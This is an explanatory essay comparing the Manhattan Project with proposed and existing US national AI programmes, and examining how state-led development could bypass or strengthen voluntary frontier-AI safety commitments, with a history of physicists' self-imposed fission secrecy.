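# The Manhattan Project as a model for national AI programmes, and what state-led development does to voluntary safety agreements

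## Background: the wartime project, degrees of state control and voluntary safety commitments

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States Army ran it from 1942, in secret and with public money, while private companies and universities did most of the work. The name is now shorthand for a large, urgent government effort to master a technology before a rival does, and politicians and researchers have proposed such efforts for artificial intelligence (AI). A national AI programme is any government effort to speed or steer the building of advanced AI, from grants and purchases to state ownership of a laboratory.

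A national AI programme would enter a field where companies already limit themselves to some degree. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, have made public safety commitments, written safety policies and founded joint bodies without a legal duty to do so. Together these form a voluntary safety regime. A state that funds, directs or owns AI development could bypass this regime or help a favoured company do so, but it could also make the commitments legally binding. How far it can go in either direction depends partly on how much of the work it controls. The American state came to control nearly all of the work on the atomic bomb.

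### The Manhattan Project as an organisation

The project began small. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that Germany seemed to be working on the problem. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. For the next two years the effort was mostly university physics, modestly funded by civilian science officials. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, dates the change to early 1942, when the United States was at war, officials feared that Germany was ahead, and time had replaced money as the constraint.

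In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of four methods of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. This required factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build. On 13 August the Corps established the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York. On 17 September the Army gave command of the project to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon. A Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the civilian research office, made the main technical decisions on the advice of Groves and the senior scientists. Scientists had dominated the project until then, but in Gosling's account they now played a supporting role in a construction enterprise that the Army ran. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. Secrecy and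 White House backing then let Groves make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations".

Groves spread the work over three main sites. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, contractors separated the rare form of uranium that a uranium bomb needs. The Army took 59,000 acres there, moved about 1,000 families off the land and built a town that grew to 75,000 people. The government owned just about everything in the town, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. Columbia University, the University of California at Berkeley and the University of Chicago did much of the research behind the plants.

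The spending shows which parts of the project were largest. These are the costs to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes them from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Item | Cost, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
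| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The two main production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, accounted for more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, the site most people picture, accounted for about 4 percent.

Official totals for the project's cost differ slightly. Gosling gives approximately $2.2 billion "by the end of the war". The monthly accounts in the Atomic Energy Commission's history, which a reader copied out beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), reach $2.19 billion only in December 1946. The same accounts add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945. So the usual "about $2 billion" is fair for the whole project but somewhat high for the wartime bombs. Wellerstein, a historian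 of nuclear secrecy, puts the cost at around $30 billion in 2012 prices, a little under 1 per cent of US spending on the war.

*The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), an official summary, says the workforce peaked at 130,000. Wellerstein puts the peak at 125,310, in June 1944, using the project's internal history, which Groves commissioned in late 1944 (Department of Energy, *Manhattan District History*). The peak understates how many people worked on the project in total. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 per cent a month, and by the end of 1946 the contractors had made more than 600,000 hires. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, but this assumes a constant rate of turnover, and the true rate varied widely.

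Few of these people worked for the Army. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering company M. W. Kellogg, designed the gaseous diffusion plant, and Union Carbide ran it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). Mallinckrodt, a chemical company, purified uranium compounds.

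The chemical company DuPont had the largest industrial role, building and operating Hanford, and the terms it worked under bear on later arguments about AI. Its managers did not want the job because they thought the odds of regular plutonium production by 1945 were poor, and they remembered the label "merchants of death" from the First World War. Groves urged them to accept, saying the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government reimbursed the company's costs, paid it a fee of one dollar, kept all patent rights, and indemnified it, promising to cover any losses or liabilities. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and the Chicago scientists who had invented the process became its subordinates.

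### Four degrees of state involvement

Forms of government involvement in technology differ considerably in how much control the government has. The atomic programme passed through most of these forms, so it provides convenient examples.

The state has the least control when it is a *buyer*. It pays for something that a firm has already made or would make anyway, and its influence is limited to the terms of sale. For example, Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had stored some 1,250 tons of rich uranium ore on Staten Island, and the Army bought all of it at $1.60 a pound.

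A *funder* pays for work before there is a product, so it has a say in which lines of work go forward, while the recipient still decides how to do the work. The government was the physicists' funder until 1942. In December 1941, for instance, its uranium committee gave the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on the electromagnetic method.

A state acting as a *director of private contractors* sets the goal and the timetable, and firms supply the management and labour. In January 1943 Groves told the companies building the electromagnetic plant that the first unit had to run by July, although its design was still changing. Gosling describes them as stunned. They missed the date, and when the unit failed in its trials that December, Groves shut it down himself and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. State-led development, in which the government rather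 than the firm sets the goal and the pace, begins at this degree of control, because a firm can still decide to delay the work when the government is only a buyer or funder, even if the government presses it to hurry.

Finally, the state can be the *owner* of the plants, materials and results, and at the extreme can bar anyone else from holding them. Fehner and Gosling describe how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Army's nuclear holdings to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which continued the government's monopoly over atomic research and development.

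The wartime project belongs near the top of this scale and combined two degrees of control, ownership and direction. The state owned the plants, the patents, the town and the bombs, and it directed the labour. Even the post-war monopoly did not turn the workforce into civil servants, since the Commission turned to DuPont again in 1950 to build and run new reactors in South Carolina.

Contractors still had a say under state direction. DuPont told Groves in September 1945 to find a replacement, resisted a strong plea from the Secretary of War, and left Hanford the following year. When it returned to reactor work in 1950, it demanded full responsibility for the reactors and a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that national security required them. A firm that the state badly needs can bargain over how it works, even under military direction. But DuPont could not choose the purpose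 of the work or Groves's deadline.

### What a voluntary AI safety regime consists of

The commitments that AI companies have made fall into three parts, and they differ in who can alter them.

Joint public commitments are promises that several companies make together, usually with a government as host. The White House negotiated a set with leading American developers in July 2023, and companies made another at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The most recent American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers, under which each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and deployment, keep an internal team to check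 that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the auditors' reports.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. No signatory can rewrite the joint text alone, but any of them can stop following it.

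In a frontier safety policy, a company describes the dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a delay. They contain most of the regime's operational detail, and each company can change its own policy at any time. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no external body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers read as weakening several commitments.

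The third part consists of industry bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the main one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share research and work out common safety practices. Its member companies control what it does. It does not issue licences, and companies can legally ignore its guidance.

Rost's paper tries to judge how well the voluntary AI commitments work as a system of government. He compares six arrangements, including the American regulator of medical devices and the international nuclear inspectorate, on six tests from political theory. Accountability, the most relevant test here, requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, that some forum can make it explain itself, and that somebody can impose consequences. He rates medical device regulation as strong on accountability because the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product. He rates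 the voluntary AI commitments as failing this test and three of the other five. He acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings under a framework he designed himself. He also grants that companies correct themselves, and that several have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. His narrower finding, that no outside institution can make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model under these commitments, seems hard to dispute.

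If the companies carry out the Accord, an outside auditor would see things that outsiders now mostly do not. But the auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board, so the company would still hold the power to impose consequences.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. General law also applies, since a company that advertises a safeguard it does not maintain may be deceiving its customers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm links this scrutiny to a run of security breaches by autonomous AI agents. It does not mention broken safety pledges, so the investigation is at best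 indirect evidence that such pledges have legal weight.

### Four routes round the regime

Bypass means any of four ways in which state involvement can take AI development outside these commitments.

In the simplest case, *exemption*, the state-backed developer never joined the agreement and so has no commitment to break. For example, a defence ministry might train a frontier model in its own laboratory, which has signed no commitment. Voluntary agreements leave a good deal of room for this. The Accord has six corporate signatories, and Baker Botts note that its controls do not appear to apply to the broader industry.

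In an *override*, the developer has signed safety commitments, and the state either compels it to break them or gets it to drop them in exchange for something it wants. For example, a government might offer a large contract on condition that the company removes a restriction from its safety policy. Compulsion requires legal power, but a state that is only a customer can still attempt a bargain.

*Weakened incentives* leave every promise formally in place but make it less worthwhile to keep. If a state agreed to pay for any harm that a developer's models caused, in an arrangement like DuPont's indemnity, the developer would save less money by delaying a risky release. The terms of DuPont's contract are not enough to establish whether the company took less care as a result.

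*Absorption* happens when the state takes over the regime and rewrites it, for example by replacing the companies' own release tests with an official review and deciding in private what counts as a pass. The United States took a step resembling this in June 2026, when Trump signed an order that, as Newsday reported, allows federal officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers choose whether to take part. The framework behind the order is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president that September to publish it. It is probably too early to call this absorption, because the companies still write their own policies, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the Accord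 that followed as a move back towards self-policing.

Absorption also differs from the other routes because the rewritten rules may be stricter than the old ones. After the signing, White House officials and the Accord's signatories met and agreed dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The original page, as the lawyers describe it, did not specify who the auditors would be or what they would have to test.

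## Who invokes the Manhattan Project for AI, and how well the comparison holds

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI are older than the current generation of models. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, a historian of science and a philosopher, responded to several of them, including one from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Officials have since taken up the comparison. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). But supporters of a national AI programme disagree a good deal about what the state should do in it.

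### Two proposals and two programmes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed proposal. He self-published it in June 2024 as part of *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be in charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

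Aschenbrenner doesn't think this requires nationalisation. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the cloud companies, the laboratories and the government. The state would then direct private contractors and might own little. He notes that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess an assembled one.

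Much of his case concerns safety. The laboratories have promised to do what is necessary when their systems become dangerous, but he is unsure whether anyone should stake lives on that promise. They are start-ups under commercial pressure, and competition could push all of them to race. A merged project could instead "spend some of our lead" on safety work, for instance by delaying a training run for three months. He therefore treats the weakness of these voluntary commitments as a reason to replace them. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and calls this perhaps the most important open question.

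In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, gave the idea official standing. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Washington Times, 2024). According to MeriTalk, the Commission wanted the executive to have broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI work a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence contracting. It did not propose a budget. Under this plan the state would be a very large funder and customer, the companies would keep their laboratories, and the government's influence over the pace of development would depend on the contracts. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described an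 administration and a Congress that both wanted to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating AI firms.

The Genesis Mission has the most explicit claim to the name. President Trump set it up by executive order in November 2025, and the order's opening section describes it as comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". Its purpose is narrower than either proposal's, since the Department of Energy and other science agencies are to use AI to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI. The order sets milestones at intervals from 60 to 270 days, the last of them in the summer of 2026. Converge Digest, a trade publication, found no budget, source of appropriations or multi-year spending plan in it. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, counted the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times and points out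 that officials were told to look for resources among "industry partners". Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, reported that Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were among 24 companies at the first official meeting in December 2025.

Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and the venture capitalist David Sacks and the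 former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

Although its members are senior, the Force is a task force whose job is to write a report. The White House has disclosed no budget for it, and it will not operate as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Its charter, which the members adopted on 15 October, gives them 120 days, so their recommendations are due in mid-February 2027 unless Trump extends the term. Three committees cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, and Sacks leads a study of AI risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

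The Force has competing goals. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high", and that officials told the Wall Street Journal industry would remain the main manager of AI risk. Yet Clayton also wants the public to see the government as a "cop on the beat", and is considering a legal duty on AI companies to report security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. That would be a small rule, but it would bind every developer. Democrats are doubtful, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

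Only Aschenbrenner's plan would clearly amount to state-led development. The two programmes that exist let companies set the goal and pace of frontier AI. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because he put the start of the project anywhere from late 2026 to 2028. He also expected a frightening demonstration to come first, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. Autonomous agents did break into outside systems in the summer of 2026, and the government responded with a voluntary accord and a 120-day study.

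### A defined end product

Martin and Halina think the Manhattan Project repaid its cost because it started from principles that scientists already understood. Physicists had spent about half a century working out how atoms and nuclei behave, and by 1942 most of the remaining work was engineering. The problems left, such as how to make plutonium detonate, were hard but clearly defined. The project also had a clear finish, since everyone on it knew after the Trinity test of July 1945 that it had worked. Martin and Halina found neither condition in AI, which had no settled account of what intelligence is and no agreed test for whether a machine had it.

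Defenders of the comparison can reply that a builder doesn't need a theory of intelligence if performance rises predictably with computing power. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on this premise, since he extrapolates from successive tenfold increases in computing and efficiency. Even some opponents of a Manhattan-style project accept the premise. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) write that AI development follows scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more computing power and data, and that progress therefore requires enormous investment in data centres and energy. If so, much of the work is construction, as it was at Oak Ridge, and the 2019 objection about unknown principles is much weaker.

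The objection that an AI project would have no clear finish has weakened less. The Commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which no single demonstration could establish. More important for safety, the project's leaders would need to know whether they could control what they had built. Aschenbrenner describes the hardest moment of his project as one in which measurements of the system's reliability are ambiguous, nobody quite understands what is going on, and the leaders must decide whether to pause while intelligence reports indicate that China is catching up. Groves had no equivalent problem with the bomb itself, because a test could show whether it worked and a failed bomb would not pursue aims of its own.

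### Money and scarce material

Chessen and Martell put the annual cost of both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at about 0.4 per cent of American national output, equivalent to $100 billion today. For the Manhattan Project, that share appears to be for the costliest year. The project spent $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, or about $470 million a year over four years. National output averaged roughly $200 billion a year, so the average share was closer to a quarter of one per cent. The $100 billion is a round figure, since American output now exceeds $30 trillion and 0.4 per cent of that is at least $120 billion.

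| What the money buys | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Manhattan Project, in 2019 money | about $30 billion | Martin and Halina |
| One year at 0.4 per cent of national output, as of 2025 | about $100 billion | Chessen and Martell |
| Amazon's planned AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers | up to $50 billion | Zhang |
| Training one frontier model in 2027 (a forecast from 2025) | up to $100 billion | Chessen and Martell |
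| Chips and power for Aschenbrenner's project (a forecast from 2024) | trillions | Aschenbrenner |

Martin and Halina argued in 2019 that no AI project came close to the Manhattan Project's cost and that governments rarely commit such sums in peacetime. Congress, for example, cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its expected cost had risen to $12 billion. The unfunded Genesis order suggests they were right about governments, but they did not foresee how much private companies would spend. One Amazon pledge, for one class of customer, is larger than the entire cost of the bomb in 2019 dollars.

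The Manhattan Project paid for essentially the entire field, because atomic bombs had no private market. The same share of economic output today might pay for a single AI model in 2027, if the forecast is right, and the state would be one large investor among several. To dominate the field by spending alone, it would need something like Aschenbrenner's trillions. By Chessen and Martell's figure, each trillion equals about ten years of spending at the wartime peak rate.

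The state could avoid this problem by controlling the scarce material instead of buying it. The wartime Army held both the uranium ore and the plants that processed it. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, most of which belongs to private firms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, including by controlling the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government that used the Act to claim enough computing power could in effect prevent frontier training outside its own project, without nationalising any company. This seems to me the defenders' best answer on the point, though the government has not yet used the power in this way.

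Zhang argues that Washington has been moving the other way. The wartime government kept the patents, whereas under the Genesis order the energy secretary has to secure access to proprietary data and negotiate who will own the results. Zhang calls this a decline from owner to tenant. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related point about finance in an October 2026 Financial Times column. He describes the Manhattan Project as the model of industrial policy run by state experts, whereas AI grew out of a period when research budgets moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose.

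Tooze argues that private finance also affects how people hear warnings. The leading figures in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, listeners immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their position. State money would not necessarily remove such conflicts. Tooze notes that much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996 went to private contractors, who did their best to keep Washington alarmed.

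### Secrecy that can hold

Aschenbrenner concedes that AI companies protect their secrets poorly, and this is his main reason for wanting a government project. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protection would require vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks security alone justifies the project, because a developer gains little from its own precautions if a less careful rival has its weights.

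Chessen and Martell reply that the knowledge has already spread. They say current methods have spread rapidly around the world since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect any attempt to restrict AGI knowledge to fail and slow American progress. Martin and Halina add that the bomb project drew on an unusual concentration of talent. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one goal. AI researchers work for competing firms in many countries, and few would accept a remote laboratory under military secrecy.

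These arguments concern different secrets. A government could plausibly guard a model's weights and the newest training methods, even though it cannot recall ideas that researchers have published. Martin and Halina describe a similar division in nuclear physics, where researchers published basic work openly before and after the war while the state classified the engineering solutions. The comparison therefore holds better for a finished model than for the field as a whole. The protection would last only until somebody else trained an equally good model.

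### A close rival and a decisive lead

The wartime scientists worked urgently because they feared a German bomb, and Martin and Halina thought in 2019 that no worry about AI came close to that fear. Their judgement is now out of date, at least in Washington, where the Commission and, more recently, Clayton have treated falling behind China as the central danger. Chessen and Martell oppose the Manhattan model but also describe China as a formidable competitor. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its power generation was growing five times as fast as America's. American controls on chip exports do hold China back, but it can partly compensate by using more chips of older designs and using them more efficiently.

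Their conclusion is the opposite of the Commission's. If the contest is about building data centres and power stations quickly, it suits China's strengths, and a militarised crash programme could start a race that the United States might not win. The Allies overestimated the German project, so a strong belief that a rival is close is also weak evidence that it is. Whether a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose depends on what the winner would gain.

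Aschenbrenner thinks the winner would gain almost everything. He expects AI systems to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year, after which a lead of months could decide a military conflict. He thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Chessen and Martell call the idea of a "wonder weapon" a misleading inheritance from the Manhattan Project. They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology and, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argue that such technologies favour the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, even if another country invents them.

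The example of electricity supports their view. Every modern military depends on it, yet governments kept their weapons secret without taking over the whole industry, by guarding the last stages of design and production. The same would probably be true of AI if adapting a model for military use took years. It would be less true if a new system could adapt itself, or could improve its successors so quickly that a rival never caught up. The disagreement over a decisive lead is therefore mostly about the speed of automated research, which cannot be determined from the history of the bomb.

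Gibbons sees another problem with treating AI as a weapon. A president who launches a nuclear missile causes the harm directly, whereas most of the harm from a company's release of a model would come later, from people who use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. She cites two other analysts who find no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that its users can improve. A programme built around finishing first would not by itself determine who should have access afterwards, which is the main safety question for these dangers.

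### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner and Gibbons both object to leaving such decisions to individual executives. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine a chief executive with final command of a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and military norms have restrained state power for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress as a whole did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

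But control of American nuclear weapons also rests with one person, the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on this authority and that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Moving control of AI from a company to the White House would bring in public institutions, but it could also leave one individual in charge. Much would depend on whether Congress, the courts or an independent body could refuse permission, which the name "Manhattan Project" does not specify.

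Martin and Halina find only one good parallel between the Manhattan Project and AI development. The project's scientists could build the bomb but had little say in how the government used it, and Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to be in the same position. A company whose safety policy depends on its own staff being able to stop a release therefore has reason to ask who would hold that power after a merger.

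### Apollo, Warp Speed and the electrical grid

Chessen and Martell propose a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project but modelled on Apollo, which was public and led by civilians. It would fund AI education, civilian uses such as health care, a national data infrastructure, new energy supply and technical approaches that commercial laboratories neglect. It would also fund safety and security research, have government and industry test models together for national security threats, and use diplomacy to avoid escalation with China.

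Chessen and Martell argue for openness as a way to keep public trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but lost public confidence, partly through its association with weapons. Secret military development of AGI would invite the same suspicion. Openness would also help safety more directly, because outside researchers could examine the evidence and the public would learn of accidents. However, Apollo was still a race against a rival with a deadline, and a fire during a ground test killed three of its astronauts in 1967. Chessen and Martell's programme would give safety work more money and more outside scrutiny, but they do not name any body that could hold back a dangerous model.

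Operation Warp Speed, the American effort of 2020 to produce Covid-19 vaccines, kept funding separate from approval. The government backed several companies at once, much as the wartime project pursued four ways of making bomb material at the same time. It paid for manufacturing before trials had finished, even though the vaccines might fail, while the Food and Drug Administration still decided whether anyone could use them. An AI programme on this pattern could fund faster development and make release depend on an outside judgement of safety. No American regulator has that general power over frontier models, so a government that copied only the funding would leave out the safety check.

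Martin and Halina suggest a less dramatic comparison, the electrical grid. Private firms built it piecemeal, people argued over what form it should take and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. A government that followed this example would focus less on reaching a single goal and more on regulating the many firms that build and use AI. The weakness of this model is that it is slow. Regulators had decades to learn about electricity, but Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period of AI development to last about a year, which is why he prefers a government project to ordinary regulation.

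## Safety, secrecy and dissent inside the Manhattan Project

Three years before the Army took charge of the atomic bomb project, a handful of physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to agree not to publish results that could help anyone build a bomb. No law obliged anyone to join them, and their effort is the closest thing to a voluntary safety regime in the bomb's history.

### The attempt to withhold fission results

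In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, saw that if each split nucleus released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a growing chain reaction, which could drive a bomb. He wanted to keep any evidence of these extra neutrons from the Germans.

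Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, warning that physicists in New York might ask for a halt to publication and promising to send a cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

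The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and his fellow émigré Edward Teller wanted to hold their papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to wait. Szilard's friends then cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan could work but went along with it.

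Joliot-Curie replied in early April that he preferred to publish at once. Columbia released its papers, and the French followed with an article estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the German war office had a secret nuclear project by the end of the month.

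The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news release which wrongly stated that an American group had already announced the French result. Szilard argued that a group that kept publishing would put itself at a disadvantage, because it would reveal its results to the others without learning theirs. But this was true only if the others kept withholding their results, and Columbia gave up within days.

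A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral attending the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that described, without Turner quite realising it, how to make plutonium for a bomb. In June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on the first step of the same process, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

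Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper touching on fission before printing it. His committee would clear the harmless papers and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. The withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, this arrangement covered all American fission research without any government involvement.

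Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed in 1939, so it probably succeeded because of different circumstances rather than a better design. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, so a few editors could enforce the agreement. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard lacked, and participants did not have to trust a foreign laboratory.

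The physicists had agreed to withhold their results but not to slow their research. Keeping results from Germany helped the American effort, so in 1940 self-restraint was compatible with national loyalty. An agreement to delay the bomb would have conflicted with that loyalty, and the history of Breit's committee gives little reason to expect that physicists would have kept it.

It is unclear how much the secrecy achieved. Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water instead, so Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

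After 1942 the Army was responsible for secrecy, and Groves could enforce it with guards, vetting and the threat of prosecution. These measures hid the project from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, describes as mistaken a 1944 claim in the project's internal history that counter-intelligence had stopped any substantial loss of information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. Even successful censorship revealed something, since Soviet scientists had noticed as early as 1940 that well-known American names were disappearing from the journals.

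### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a larger one in heavy hydrogen. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that such a reaction could not happen.

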